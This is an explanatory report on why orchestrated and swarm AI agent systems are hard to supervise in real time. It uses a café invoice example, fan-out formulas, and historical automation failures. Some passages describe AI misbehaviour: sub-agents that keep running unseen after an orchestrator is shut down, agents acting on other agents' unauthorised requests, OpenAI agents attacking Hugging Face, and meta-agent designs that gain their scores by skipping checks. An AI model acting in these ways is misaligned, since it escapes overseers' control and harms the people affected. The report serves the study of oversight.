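# Orchestrated and swarm AI agent systems, and how to supervise what no one can watch in real time

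## What orchestrators, super-agents, meta-agents and swarms are

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as a search engine or a payment system, reads the result and plans the next step. Developers now often join several agents into one system. One agent may hand out the work, or the agents may divide it among themselves. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's government agency for information technology and media, gives the usual reasons for combining agents. Agents can specialise or work in parallel, and a developer can restrict each one to the tools and permissions its part of the job needs.

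Such groups are hard to supervise. A person can read what one agent does, but when many agents act at once and write to one another, their actions and messages come faster than anyone can read them, and some of the actions cannot be undone. The *principal*, the person or organisation the agents act for, is still accountable for the result.

The terms are new and people use them loosely, so an example helps. Suppose a coffee supplier emails a café chain an invoice for 120 bags at £10 each. The chain's accounts show an order for 120 bags, but the signed delivery note in the supplier's order system shows that only 100 arrived. Someone has to compare the three records, work out what the chain owes, pay it and reply to the supplier.

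### A single agent

IMDA finds no consensus definition of "agent", but finds that agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a user's goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, uses a stricter definition, in which an agent consists of a language model, a *harness* and a *scaffold*. The harness is the software that turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes into input for the model. The scaffold adds particular tools, memory and access to services. A system without the loop of planning, acting and observing does not count as an agent under this definition. Reid and colleagues also warn that "planning" is shorthand for producing output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it.

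Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe the loop formally. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $O_t$, which covers only part of the state of its surroundings. It updates its memory $M_t$ from the old memory, the new observation, its earlier reasoning and the outcome of its last action. The model then generates reasoning $Z_t$ from the memory and the observation, and an action $A_t$ from the reasoning and the memory. The action changes the surroundings and the cycle starts again. In the cafés' case, $O_t$ might be the supplier's email, $Z_t$ a plan to compare it with the order, and $A_t$ a query to the accounts. Partial observation matters because an agent that has read the email and the order, but not yet the delivery note, would reasonably pay for 120 bags.

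What an agent can do depends on more than its model. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) use $S = (M, H, E, U)$ as their unit of analysis: the model, the harness, the environment in which it acts, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. On this view, a model that can only read the cafés' accounts and the same model with authority to pay from them are two different systems, and the second needs much closer watching. Zhu and Cai keep affected parties, such as the supplier, separate from the formula because they bear consequences without having delegated anything.

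An *instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own context (the text available to the model). The cafés could start fifty instances of the same invoice agent, and none would have any information about the others unless something connected them. A *transcript* is the record of one agent's reasoning, messages and actions (Reid and colleagues call it a trace). When one agent handles the invoice, there is only one transcript, and the *overseer*, the person responsible for watching the system and able to stop it, can read all of it.

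### An orchestrator and its sub-agents

An *orchestrator* is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. The agents that it starts and directs are *sub-agents*. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, a test of how well language models do this job, define the act of starting one precisely. The orchestrator specifies

$$\phi_i = (r_i, m_i, \tau_i, c_i)$$

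for sub-agent $i$: a role, a model to run it, a set of tools, and a local context, which is the sub-task and whatever background the orchestrator passes on.

For the invoice, the orchestrator might start one sub-agent to read the correspondence, one to search the accounts and one to check the supplier's order system. They run at the same time and report back. The orchestrator concludes that the chain owes £1,000, tells the accounts sub-agent to pay it and has the correspondence sub-agent write to the supplier.

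The orchestrator decides how to split the job and what to conclude from the answers. Each sub-agent still chooses how to do its own part and what to put in its report. There are now four transcripts, and the orchestrator's contains the instructions and reports but not what the sub-agents read to produce those reports. If the third sub-agent opened the delivery note for a different week, the orchestrator's transcript would show only "100 bags delivered". Gao and colleagues test an extreme version of this arrangement by barring the orchestrator from using tools and hiding part of the task from it, so that it has to work through its sub-agents. An overseer who follows only the orchestrator is similarly limited to what the sub-agents report. To see more, someone has to join the separate transcripts and the messages between the agents into one record.

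When someone shuts down an orchestrator, its sub-agents may keep running out of sight, which Reid and colleagues list among the known failures. In consultations with firms in mid-2026, they also found that organisations seldom connect agents on purpose. The main exception is coding tools that start worker agents.

### A super-agent across several systems

"Super-agent" is largely a product term for a single agent that takes a broad goal and works across several domains or business systems, usually through specialist agents. *AI Superagents*, a page by the business software seller Salesforce, gives "Primary Agent" and "Orchestrator Agent" as other names. The page is good evidence of how vendors use the word, but not of how well the products work. A super-agent has the structure of an orchestrator but a wider reach. It gives the user one entry point to permanent specialist agents, which different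 departments may own, and to agents from other companies that connect through a common protocol.

The cafés' manager types "sort out the coffee invoice". The super-agent passes the request to a correspondence agent, then to an agent built by the finance department, then to one run by the supplier. These three agents share a memory that holds the manager's identity and the conversation so far. Three agents now make decisions: the super-agent chooses which agents to ask, the finance agent applies its department's rules, and the supplier's agent answers on the supplier's behalf.

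Another organisation also holds part of the record. Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation keeps its own logs, which are not combined by default. The cafés' overseer can see the question sent to the supplier's agent and the reply, but can't check how that agent arrived at it. The manager sees even less, just one conversation with an answer at the end. Salesforce describes safeguards that hand a request to a person when a specialist agent repeatedly fails, times out or asks for clarification too many times. These would catch an agent that is stuck, but not one that pays £1,200 without running into any of those problems.

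### Meta-agents

A *meta-agent* is an agent that directs or designs other agents. One that directs agents while they work is an orchestrator under another name. One that designs agents writes their instructions and chooses their tools. Some systems do both. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) presents three meta-agents that persist from task to task while the working agents beneath them change. An "Orchestrator" makes the plan, an "Architect" decides how to carry it out and keeps a library of reusable agent definitions, and a "Monitor" checks the run against rules. The paper rejects a version with only a planner and an executor because it merged the checking with the work and lost independent oversight.

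What an overseer ought to read depends on whether a meta-agent is directing work or designing agents. Mistakes in directing the invoice job appear in that job's transcripts. But if the meta-agent designs a "supplier dispute agent" and fails to give it access to delivery notes, every instance will repeat the mistake in every later dispute. The overseer would find the cause in the design, which the meta-agent may have written weeks before, rather than in the payments.

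### Swarms

In the strict sense, a *swarm* is a large group of agents that divide work among themselves without a director. They coordinate through messages or a shared store, such as a folder or message board where they leave notes for each other. Arunkumar and colleagues describe it alongside the chain, in which each agent passes its output to the next, and the star, in which a central coordinator talks to all the others. A swarm resembles a mesh, in which collaboration is more decentralised.

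Current usage is much looser. *SemaClaw* (2026) applies "stateless swarm" to systems in which an agent works until another seems better suited and then hands over control. These systems have no coordinator, and they need not be large or have agents working simultaneously. The standard example is OpenAI's Swarm, an educational framework from 2024. IMDA uses the word for agents that work at the same time and hand over when necessary. Gao and colleagues define an "Agent Swarm" as a hierarchy under a single orchestrator, which the strict sense excludes, and look for swarm behaviour where more than one sub-agent is running at once. The press can use the word for any group of AIs with a common goal, as CBS News did in *What is an "AI swarm"* after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, though the safety researcher David Krueger used the older image of a bee colony, in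 which bees divide up tasks without direction from the queen. An overseer therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether a system has a director to watch.

In the strict kind of swarm, the invoice might be handled like this. One instance reads the email and posts a note on the shared board saying that the supplier claims 120 bags. A second reads the note, checks the accounts and posts that the chain ordered 120. A third looks for the delivery note. Before the third reports back, a fourth reads the two notes on the board, sees that they agree and pays £1,200.

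No agent told the fourth to pay, and each acted reasonably on what it had read. Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation*, in which harm comes from many sensible steps rather than a single decisive one. They also note that agents tend to treat a request from another agent as if somebody had authorised it, so a note that said "ready to pay" would have made things worse. The board is the nearest thing to a common record, but it shows only what the agents posted. To learn what each agent had read before it acted, an overseer also needs their transcripts, in the right order. Because there is no chief agent to stop, the overseer would have to close the board or cut off the payment tool.

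### Before, during and after

People can supervise any of these systems before it acts, while it runs, or afterwards. *Human in the loop* means that a person must approve an action before it happens. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase has taken on several meanings from different fields: preventing unintended harm (aviation), authorising consequential acts (the debate over autonomous weapons), and supplying data for further training (machine learning). *Human on the loop* means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) gives the example of a customer service supervisor who follows live conversations between an AI agent and customers and decides, without being prompted, when to take one over.

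In IMDA's scheme, a person may approve every action, approve only the significant ones, approve only critical steps and failures, or simply observe, with a possible audit later. If the manager of the cafés approves every payment, she has a chance to catch the £1,200 one, but if she only has to approve payments above £2,000, it goes out without her seeing it.

Supervision can also begin before the agent starts work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers, most of them at Microsoft, and found four kinds of oversight work: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. For oversight once the system is running, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) distinguishes synchronous oversight, in which a person watches live and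 can intervene at once, from asynchronous oversight through logs and audits. It also warns that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight.

A *monitor* does much of the watching. It is software, often a language model, that checks agents' actions or reasoning and raises alarms. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated systems that track behaviour in real time and either halt it or call a person. How urgent this is depends partly on whether anyone can undo the action, and that report classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. Reid and colleagues add that once an action crosses into another organisation, the sender can no longer reverse it alone and has to ask that organisation for help or sue.

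*Supervision in real time* means that an overseer can see an action and stop it before its effect is irreversible. The overseer must notice, judge and stop the action between the moment it becomes visible and the moment its effect is fixed. The length of that window depends on the action. If the cafés' bank holds transfers until the evening, a manager who checks at five o'clock is supervising payments in real time. If transfers are instant, a person watching a live screen may not be able to stop them in time. Approval in advance meets the definition because the action can't proceed until a person approves it. A review the next morning can still correct a draft letter or an entry in the chain's own books, but it comes too late to stop the payment.

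Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), likewise treat live monitoring and the power to override as requirements of meaningful oversight, and doubt that emergency switches and rollbacks will always work on agents that act very fast and start further agents. Even a working switch would meet only the second requirement. Zhu and Cai call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and the invoice example shows why. If every version of the story had the same approval step before the payment tool, the manager of the single agent could check one transcript to see whether it looked at the delivery note. In the swarm, she would receive a request for £1,200 from the fourth instance, with two attached notes that agree with each other.

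## One operator and many machines, 1983 to 2022

Relying on a person to take over from a machine was already a weak safeguard in the factories and cockpits of the early 1980s. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined what happens to the operators who remain after engineers automate an industrial process. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong, and people are bad at both.

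Experiments going back to 1950 had found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms therefore have to detect the problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is even harder. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that feel and is out of practice at the controls, although the emergency probably calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process back to manual.

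Bainbridge's most relevant argument here is that nobody can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules when it makes decisions that engineers can fully specify, because it makes them faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, but if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for that either. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If a person must check the details, she wrote, the computer has to decide by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even when this is less efficient.

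Her paper bases its argument on other people's experiments, and not all of it carries over to AI agents. The half-hour limit applies to screens where almost nothing happens, whereas the overseer of a busy group of agents has far too much to read. The argument about speed carries over better. Language models don't follow fully specified rules, so even an overseer who could keep up would have no such rules to check them against. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies her point about fading skills to people who oversee agents today.

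The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the standard account of *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals, a machine pursues them through its own sensors and controls, and the person steps in to handle exceptions. He divided the supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine the plan, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. A supervisor who intervenes only for exceptions has spare time, and roboticists wanted to use that time to have each person supervise more robots.

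### How many machines per person

*Fan-out* is the number of machines that one person can supervise at once. Researchers calculate it from two estimates for each robot. *Neglect time* ($NT$) is how long the robot can go unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and *interaction time* ($IT$) is how long a person needs to bring its performance back up.

In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, began with the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. Each cycle consists of some attention followed by some neglect, so the share is $IT/(IT+NT)$. (They wrote "interaction effort" instead of time, because much of the work is mental and hard to clock.) Fan-out is how many such shares fit into the whole of the person's time:

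$$FO = \frac{IT + NT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains the same formula with a timeline. While the first robot runs unattended, the person can attend to $NT/IT$ others, and the "plus one" counts the first robot.

Suppose each of the café chain's invoice agents can work for 12 minutes before somebody has to spend 3 minutes checking it. Each agent then takes up a fifth of a supervisor's time. Fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5, so the chain would need 200 people to supervise 1,000 agents.

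One person could manage at most five agents, and only with perfect timing. The supervisor would attend to the first agent from minute 0 to minute 3, the second from minute 3 to minute 6, and so on, finishing with the fifth at minute 15, just as the first needed attention again. Real agents don't need attention on such a regular schedule. If the 12 minutes of working alone and the 3 minutes of attention are only averages, and the actual times vary at random as the simplest queueing model assumes, each request waits 3.7 minutes on average. On average, one of the five agents is waiting at any moment, yet the supervisor is idle a fifth of the time because requests bunch together.

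In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added such waits to a simulation of uncrewed aircraft. The number of aircraft that one operator could control fell by up to 67%. The biggest cause was operators failing to notice that an aircraft needed help, which reduced capacity more than the queue itself. Capacity fell by 36% even when the aircraft were so automated that the operator handled only exceptions.

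The two times in the formula aren't constants either. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. Crandall and colleagues also account for switching between robots, since a robot's performance may keep falling while its operator works out what has happened. Neglect time is shorter in a cluttered environment, and they also make it shorter when the operator sets a higher standard of performance. The cafés could therefore raise their calculated fan-out by tolerating more wrong payments.

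Neglect time is also hard to measure, since a failing robot can look busy. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that moves quickly towards its target but into a dead end. Its speed towards the goal is high, but a person who sees the map will intervene long before it drops. People who don't trust a robot also intervene sooner. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* therefore used activity time, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. This can differ from how long a person is willing to leave it alone. Two decades later, *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) built that difference into a new model, which separates how long a robot can manage by itself from how long the human believes it can. The model predicted the results of their study better than the two most common fan-out models, both of which overestimated fan-out.

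Mixed teams need a different test. Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to all the others:

$$NT_i \geq \sum_{j \neq i} IT_j \quad \text{for every robot } i$$

Five identical invoice agents barely pass, because each can wait 12 minutes while the supervisor spends 3 minutes on each of the other four. If the chain replaces one of them with a payments agent that can wait only 6 minutes, the team fails. An average over a mixed group of agents is therefore a poor guide to staffing, because the agent that needs the quickest attention sets the limit.

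### When the machines affect one another

All this arithmetic treats the machines as independent. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent only if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Teams of AI agents usually break both conditions, because instances of the same agent are interchangeable and one agent's output is often another's input. The swarm overpaid the coffee invoice because its instances were not independent, and a supervisor who checked each one separately might have found nothing wrong.

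The number of possible links grows much faster than the number of agents. Each of $n$ agents can affect $n-1$ others, and counting every pair once gives

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Ten agents have 45 possible links between them, and 1,200 agents have 719,400. About 1,200 agents took part in the incident at Hugging Face in July 2026.

Adding supervisors does little about this. In the example of 1,000 agents and 200 supervisors, each supervisor's five agents have 10 possible links among them, so the 200 groups contain only 2,000 of the 499,500 possible links. The other 99.6% are between agents supervised by different people. In practice, an agent may exchange messages with only a few others. An orchestrator that passes on all messages reduces the links to one per sub-agent, but every link then depends on the orchestrator. A shared message board also reduces the number of links, but one bad post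 can reach every agent that reads the board.

*A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in an Australian Army journal, describes the same difficulty in military teams. As a team gains members, human or machine, sharing information and coordinating messages takes more work, and one malfunction can spread to the others and grow.

### One commander and a hundred robots

Researchers studying human control of robot swarms gave up on having the operator attend to each machine. The standard survey, by Andreas Kolling and colleagues in 2016, compares systems by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. If the robots work independently, effort grows in proportion to their number, as in the fan-out formula. If the operator also has to coordinate them, it grows faster. If the robots coordinate themselves and the operator commands the group as a whole, effort can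 in principle stay the same however many there are.

The operator of such a swarm might choose among prepared behaviours, change a setting that every robot shares, or steer a few leaders that the rest follow. These methods save attention but give up detailed control. Kolling and colleagues, quoted in *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, write that a swarm's global behaviours "are not explicitly stated and, instead, emerge from local interactions". The effect of a command can therefore appear only later, and an impatient operator who sends a second command may spoil the first.

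The largest outdoor test came from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that ran six field exercises at military training towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on the last exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They belonged to one of the two competing teams, and their answer is an emphatic yes. This went against earlier work, including Adams's own early thesis research. She told IEEE Spectrum that earlier studies had found that a person's workload rose with the number of ground robots and that overall performance often fell.

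The swarm combined small wheeled robots and drones, which cost about $750 to $3,900 each. The team could also add simulated vehicles, which looked much the same to the person in charge. The missions were to search a mock town, gather intelligence, find a high-value target and secure it. Printed tags stood in for civilians, enemies and explosives, and some tags could disable a vehicle that came too close. A single "swarm commander" worked inside a building, out of sight of the vehicles, and used a virtual-reality headset to give orders on a three-dimensional model of the town.

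Two of the system's developers, who used the interface for several hours every week, took turns as commander. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Software used these measurements to estimate mental, physical, speech and hearing workload, then combined the estimates with a value for visual workload to produce a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

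Over twelve shifts the software produced 12,181 usable scores, of which 377, or 3.1%, were in the overload range. These came from eight of the shifts. On 16 November, when visitors came to watch, one commander sent out 103 different vehicles in two hours, some of them simulated. Scores were in the overload range 16% of the time while the visitors were there and 5% of the time after they left. The next day the same commander had more than 100 vehicles working at once, all simulated. On a later shift the team sent out 140 real vehicles, but two commanders shared them.

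The workload figures are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual score came from a model of one person supervising one aircraft, and the noise meter failed much of the time. Stress appears to have raised the physical scores. More importantly, Adams and colleagues measured how hard the commanders were working but not how many of the vehicles' mistakes they noticed, so a commander with a low workload could have been supervising well or missing many of them.

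The commander could manage so many vehicles because he or she did not have to attend to them one by one. Before the mission, the team wrote a plan in phases, which the commander released with a few signals. The plan for 16 November opened with eight "tactics", such as surveying a building, and each tactic covered many vehicles. A central program, the dispatcher, could choose vehicles that were close by and had the right equipment. The vehicles found their own routes, tried to clear their own blockages and flew home when their batteries ran low. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams described the commander's job as selecting a "play" and making minor adjustments. Other people changed batteries, acted as safety spotters and looked after the network. In terms of the fan-out formula, the commander was supervising a handful of groups.

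When that arrangement broke down, workload rose quickly. One commander felt "red lined" when the dispatcher couldn't be trusted to choose vehicles, and on one shift had to pick simulated drones out of a launch area that also held real ones, knowing a mistake could endanger the crew there. The longest overload of the exercise, four minutes and fifteen seconds, came on 17 November, when the team was dealing with a failing network and had only 30 simulated vehicles loaded. Later that day, the commander launched a plan in high wind at 13:31, and drones began to fall almost at once. The interface was receiving no data from the vehicles, so the commander could not start recalling them until 13:37. On another shift, the commanders kept giving orders while the display ran at least half a minute behind, which one of them described as "flying blind."

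The trial is good evidence that one trained person can direct a hundred machines through plans and groups, but weaker evidence that one person can catch problems among them. The commander's view tended to fail when the vehicles did.

### Two failures in the stock market

By 2010 software was trading shares faster than any person could follow. On 6 May that year, at 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint staff report that September. The firm had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas an earlier one of the same size had taken more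 than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and then traded them with one another. This raised the trading volume, and the selling program sold faster in response. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

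Prices of individual shares were disrupted more severely. Many firms' programs had paused automatically when they detected the sudden fall, and the shortage of buyers left some shares trading at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices that differed by at least 60% from those of moments earlier.

People still disagree about what caused the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that they said had contributed to it, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Regulators, though, attributed much of the damage to programs reacting to one another while each did roughly what its owner had set it to do. A person watching any one of those programs would have had little reason to stop it.

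The loss at Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, began when one of its technicians failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, according to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm. The code was for the system that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. It reused a software switch that had once turned on an old trading function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August 2012, the eighth server received customers' orders with that switch on and ran the old function.

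The function should have stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order, but an earlier software change had disconnected the counter that tracked this. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, or around $10 million a minute.

From about 8 a.m., an internal system at Knight had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Knight's main tool for tracking its positions relied entirely on a person looking at it. It raised no alarm, and its screen didn't show the limits the person was supposed to check the numbers against.

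When Knight's staff stepped in, they made things worse. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and the old function then started on those as well. This closely matches what Bainbridge expected of a sudden takeover. The staff had to act at once on a fault they had never seen, knowing almost nothing about what the system was doing.

### Halts, and checks before the order

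Bainbridge had written that a process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they shouldn't build the process. US regulators' main remedies followed the first part of this advice.

One remedy was to halt trading in a share automatically when its price moved too far. From June 2010 exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they began to replace this rule with "limit up–limit down", which prevents trades outside a band around the recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading stops for five minutes. These halts begin without human action and give people minutes, instead of fractions of a second, to work out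 what happened.

The other was to check every order before it left the broker. In November 2010 the SEC adopted its Market Access Rule, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like errors of price or size. The rule was already in force when Knight's system failed. In its first case under the rule, the SEC found that Knight's controls couldn't stop orders once the firm passed its own capital limit, and fined the firm $12 million. A working limit would have stopped the orders even if no one had found the faulty server or read the emails.

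These controls also cause problems. In May 2010 the exchange's five-second pause helped, but the pauses built into trading firms' own programs removed buyers from the market. On 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening, the new bands set off nearly 1,300 halts. Many were in funds whose prices depend on the shares they hold, and traders struggled to value a fund when some of those shares weren't trading. Regulators and exchanges then had to adjust how the halts worked together.

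Such limits are also unusually easy to set in markets, because a share order has a price and a size that software can check against a limit before the order goes out. The note that misled the fourth invoice agent had neither a price nor a size. A payment limit of £1,000 would have caught the resulting mistake, but only because that happened to be the right amount for that invoice.

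## Teams of language models under an orchestrator, 2023 to 2025

Agents built on language models usually write to one another in free text, whereas a share order has a fixed form. The first frameworks for building teams of these agents differed in how much structure they imposed on that text and in what decided which agent went next.

### The first frameworks

*AutoGen*, which Microsoft researchers and academic partners released in August 2023, had agents work together by exchanging messages. In a typical pair, an assistant agent wrote code and a second agent, standing in for the user, ran it and sent back the output or the error message. Larger groups shared one chat, and a manager, usually also a language model, picked the next speaker. Developers could require a person's input before each reply.

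*MetaGPT* (2023), from the same month, replaced open conversation with standard operating procedures, the written routines companies use for recurring work. A product manager agent breaks down the requirements, an architect agent designs the system, engineer agents write the code and a tester agent checks it. The agents pass one another structured documents instead of free text. According to *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026), a survey of how agents communicate, this made the agents much less likely to make things up or become incoherent than agents in teams without such rules.

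A document in the right format can still contain a wrong number. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports an experiment that planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and tracked how many agents had adopted it after each message. In frameworks that work as a chain, such as MetaGPT, that count rose step by step as the error moved along the chain.

OpenAI's *Swarm*, the teaching framework of October 2024, coordinates agents mainly through handoffs. Each agent consists of instructions and a set of functions. SourcePulse's *swarm by openai* explains that an agent hands over by calling a function that returns another agent. If the coffee supplier complained about a short payment, the agent that reads the cafés' mail could call a function that returns a disputes agent, which would take over the conversation with its own instructions. Only one agent is in charge at a time, so an overseer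 has only one conversation to read, but the agents can't work in parallel.

### Designs that no person wrote

In all three frameworks, people wrote the roles and decided how work could pass between them. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) gave this job to a meta-agent. They treated design as a search over possible designs, with a method for exploring them and a function that scores each one. The designs were computer programs, since code can in principle express any combination of prompts, tools and steps. The researchers supplied fewer than 100 lines of basic functions, and the meta-agent only had to write one more function, which takes a task and returns an answer.

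Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, works like this:

1. The researchers can start the archive with designs that people made.
2. The meta-agent reads the archive, describes a new design in words and writes it in code. It then reviews the design twice to make sure that it is new.
3. The software runs the design on a set of validation tasks and scores it. If the code fails, the meta-agent tries to repair it, up to five times.
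4. The software adds the design and its score to the archive, and the cycle repeats from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

Hu and colleagues tried this on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid pattern into another. GPT-4 served as the meta-agent for 25 rounds, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 ran the designs. They scored the designs on 20 small puzzles and kept another 60 for the final test. In round 3 the meta-agent wrote a design that produces several answers, refines them and combines the best. Many later designs reused this idea. The best design had an elaborate feedback step that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12.

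On other tests, the designs the search found beat the best hand-made ones by 13.6 points out of 100 in reading comprehension and by 14.4% in mathematics. The tests used short questions with known answers, so the results are weak evidence about systems that make payments or send messages.

Hu and colleagues argue that readable code makes such designs easier to debug and safer. An overseer can read the program before it runs, but has no designer to ask why a step is included or missing. The closest substitute is the meta-agent's description of its idea, which may not explain why the design scored well.

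The score matters even more. Hu and colleagues point out that it could include safety, but in their experiments the meta-agent tried to maximise performance. Suppose the café chain scores designs on 20 past invoices, and one invoice in fifty involves a short delivery. The sample has a 67% chance ($0.98^{20}$) of containing no short deliveries, in which case a design that never opens a delivery note could get full marks. An overseer therefore has to examine the scoring and the test cases as well as the code.

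A milder form of this soon reached a commercial product. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an agent that tried out faulty tools dozens of times and rewrote their descriptions. Agents that used the new descriptions finished their tasks in 40% less time.

### An orchestrator's run, step by step

Anthropic described the product, a research feature, in June 2025. When a user asks for, say, all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the orchestrator, or "lead agent", works out a strategy and splits the question into parts. It immediately saves its plan to a separate memory because its context can hold only 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software cuts off anything beyond that.

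Next, the orchestrator writes a brief for each sub-agent. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Each sub-agent starts with its own context, so it doesn't receive anything the orchestrator leaves out of the brief. In Anthropic's system, early briefs were often as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a sub-agent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

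The orchestrator usually starts three to five sub-agents, which run at the same time and can each use several tools at once. This parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. In the 2025 version, the orchestrator had to wait for the whole group to finish before it could continue, and the sub-agents couldn't coordinate with one another. The orchestrator also couldn't redirect a sub-agent that was already running, so an overseer who saw one going wrong couldn't have used the orchestrator to correct it partway through.

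When the sub-agents finish, they send back summaries of what they found. These omit most of what the sub-agents read and most of the evidence of how they chose it. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of the agents chose web pages written to rank high in search engines over better sources, such as academic papers, that ranked lower. Someone who read only the summaries could easily have missed this.

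The orchestrator then merges the summaries and decides whether it needs another round. If two summaries conflict, it can't check what the sub-agents read unless they saved it. Anthropic suggests that sub-agents store longer results as files and send the orchestrator only a reference, to avoid a "game of telephone". This preserves the full text, but it helps only if someone opens the file.

Finally, a separate citation agent reads the report and the documents to match each claim with its source. This can expose a claim that has no source, but it wouldn't catch the mistake of the sub-agent that opened the delivery note for the wrong week, because "100 bags delivered" would match that note.

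No single context holds the whole run. If five sub-agents read 100,000 tokens each and send back 1,000 each, the team has read 500,000 tokens, two and a half times what the orchestrator could hold, and the orchestrator has received 5,000, or 1%. This is deliberate, since sub-agents are used to cover more material than fits in one context. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study led by Google researchers, describe the drawback of splitting up the work as a "coordination tax", because a team has to compress into messages what a single agent would keep in one memory.

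When users complained that Anthropic's agents missed obvious information, the engineers couldn't tell why until they began recording full traces of the runs. Even with full traces, working out which agent caused a failure is itself a research problem. Anthropic also monitors the agents' patterns of decisions and interactions, but not the contents of individual conversations, to protect users' privacy. This monitoring can reveal that fifty sub-agents are working on a simple question, as happened in early versions, but probably not that a summary is wrong.

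### What the extra agents bought

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. A gain of that size would raise a score of 40 to about 76. Willison (2025), a software developer who had doubted that such systems were worth the trouble, wrote the day after Anthropic published its account that it had changed his mind.

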